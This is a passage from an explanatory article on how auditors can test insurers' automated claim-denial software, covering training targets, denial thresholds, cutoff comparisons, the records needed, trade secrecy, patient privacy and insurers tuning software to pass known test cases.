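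The outcome can also depend on where the decisive fact appears in the file. PxDx, for example, would respond to a Crohn's code on the bill but not to the same diagnosis in the patient's chart. The auditor should therefore test three versions of the claim, with the same fact in the bill, the chart or a scanned letter.

For nH Predict, the auditor could add the wound infection on day 13. An estimate made at admission would not change, which is acceptable for a planning tool. The auditor would then have to check whether the coverage end date was adjusted for the infection or still based on the estimate.

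### Finding out what the model learned to predict

A model learns to reproduce whatever outcome its makers choose, called the training target. If that target is how long past patients stayed or what reviewers approved, the model learns to predict those outcomes rather than what the policy promised.

A high accuracy score can hide this difference. Suppose 1,000 patients all qualify for care and past reviewers wrongly refused 100 of them. If accuracy means agreement with those reviewers, a model that copies them exactly scores 100 percent and refuses the same 100 people, while a model that applies the policy correctly scores 90 percent. Pokharel and colleagues, one of whom works for UnitedHealth's Optum division, likewise measured agreement with past human decisions, so their 94 percent is the share of correct answers only if those decisions were correct. Their system is meant to find and explain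 policy language for human reviewers, who make the decision.

A model trained on its own results can also become stricter over time. The ten patients who needed between 8 and 41 days of care needed 20 on average. If the insurer stops paying at day 20, their recorded stays average 15.8 days. If it then stops paying at day 16 for ten similar patients, their stays average 14 days, and a 14-day limit for the next ten lowers the average to 12.8. The estimate falls by more than a third although patients' needs haven't changed. In this example a median would fall only from 17 days to 16.5, so an auditor needs to know whether the software calculates a mean or a median.

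Outcomes of independent appeals seem to be a better, though still limited, target. Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, trained models to predict the results of about 74,000 of these appeals in New York and California from short descriptions. The best model was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing that the denial would stand. Gartner warns against treating the predictions as the appropriate outcomes, because the records contain biases and cover only people who appealed.

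Independent reviewers' decisions on a random sample would be a better target. For nursing facilities, the reviewers would record the day each patient stopped meeting Medicare's coverage test, which may be later than the day the patient left the facility.

### Plotting denials against settings and targets

Former EviCore employees said the company sent more requests to reviewers when its savings were too low. An auditor can investigate such a claim by rerunning the same old requests at several settings. The insurer's staff decide whatever each setting sends them, and independent reviewers decide the same files. The results might look like this for 10,000 requests, of which 500 fall outside the policy:

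| Chance of approval needed for automatic approval | Denials | Correct denials | Wrongful denials | Wrongful payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 250 | 230 | 20 | 270 |
| 75% | 380 | 340 | 40 | 160 |
| 85% | 540 | 420 | 120 | 80 |
| 95% | 760 | 450 | 310 | 50 |

Moving from 60 to 75 percent prevents 110 wrongful payments and adds 20 wrongful denials, a trade-off many policyholders might accept. Moving from 85 to 95 percent prevents only 30 wrongful payments and adds 190 wrongful denials, so an insurer that chose the highest setting would have to explain why.

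The auditor can then plot the actual setting for each month alongside the savings the company had promised its clients. If the setting repeatedly rises after savings fall short, and internal messages give no medical reason, money is the likely explanation. One such rise would prove little, since the company might have raised the setting after finding that doctors were ordering too many scans.

Companies that review claims for several insurers allow a further comparison. If a company uses the same software on similar requests but sets it more strictly for clients whose contracts let the company keep the savings than for clients who pay a flat fee, the contract is probably influencing the setting.

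### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

The software automatically approves requests that score just above a threshold and sends those just below it to reviewers. The patients in the two groups are nearly identical, including in their health, so any large difference in what happens to them afterward probably comes from the review. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

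Suppose the cutoff is 85 and the auditor examines 200 requests that scored 84 and 200 that scored 85. Independent reviewers find that 194 in each group meet the policy. The insurer pays for everyone in the higher group, while its staff refuse 30 people in the lower one. At most six of those refusals can be correct, so at least 24 are wrongful. The auditor could also compare how many people in each group return to the hospital, though a reliable comparison would take thousands of cases. The results apply only to people near the cutoff, and the method fails if doctors can learn the score and adjust their requests to pass.

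For a roof, the cutoff might be eight hail hits per slope. Inspectors could check whether slopes with seven hits have more useful life left than slopes with eight. If adjusters report 85 slopes with six hits, 150 with seven, 30 with eight and 70 with nine, the weather probably didn't cause the jump at seven. Some adjusters are probably stopping their count one short of the cutoff, which a review of the photographs could confirm.

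### Records an auditor needs

Most of these tests are impossible if the insurer has overwritten the software or never logged its output.

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Each version of the software, with the instructions given to any language model | Rerun a decision on the version that made it |
| The policy and coverage criteria in force on the day | Avoid judging an old claim by new terms |
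| Dated inputs for each claim | See which facts the software had |
| Every score, estimate, summary and recommendation | Compare the output with the final decision |
| Thresholds, with the date and reason for each change | Plot settings against denials |
| Overrides in both directions and the records each reviewer opened | Separate the software's errors from people's |
| Training data and target | Find out what the model learned to predict |
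| Savings targets, staff evaluations and contracts | Look for financial pressure |

The records should begin before the insurer adopted the software, so that the auditor can compare the two periods. An insurer that rents a language model from another company needs a contract that keeps old versions available, or at least a saved copy of all of the model's inputs and outputs.

### Secrecy, privacy and gaming

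An insurer can let auditors run the tests that change facts on its own computers without handing over any code, even if it or its vendor objects that the software is a trade secret. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota denied patients access to nH Predict's source code because the code was irrelevant to their contract claims, and it did not rule on secrecy. Auditors also need the training target and the history of the thresholds, which a regulator could keep confidential. Testing without the code will miss a rule that affects one rare kind of claim unless a test case happens to trigger it.

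Most tests can use invented files, which avoids the problem of patient privacy. When a test needs real files, US health privacy rules already let insurers disclose them to their regulators, and an outside auditor can work from files without names. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) tested software that removes identifying details from reports on denied claims. Without the software, 100 reports contained 280 identifiers, nearly all of them claim numbers or insurers' names. With it, a language model judged 98 of the 100 reports fully compliant with privacy rules. Only one of the 280 identifiers was a pattern of protected health information, so the study is weak evidence of how well the software hides patients' identities. The auditor also has to preserve the facts that decide a claim. For example, moving every date in a file by the same number of days hides when the patient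 was ill but keeps the length of the stay.

An insurer that knows the test cases could tune its software to pass them. Volkswagen went further and programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test. Auditors can guard against this by writing new cases for each test and mixing some into the ordinary queue. Language models now make new cases easy to produce. *InsClaimBench* used GPT-5.6 Sol to write its claims, and when the researchers had a DeepSeek model write them instead, accuracy on whether to pay changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. If the software does much better on the auditor's cases than on a random sample of the insurer's real decisions, the insurer should have to explain the difference.

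A program can be useful without settling a policy's vague terms. Vernie and Grabmair's work partly supports the objection that some policies are too vague to turn into conditions, since nine capable models produced different interpretations of the same law. The program can still check the clear parts, such as dates, ages and dollar limits, and leave the rest to a person. It can also identify criteria that are more exact than the policy, such as the eight-hit rule for hail damage, and the auditor can ask the insurer for the evidence behind them.
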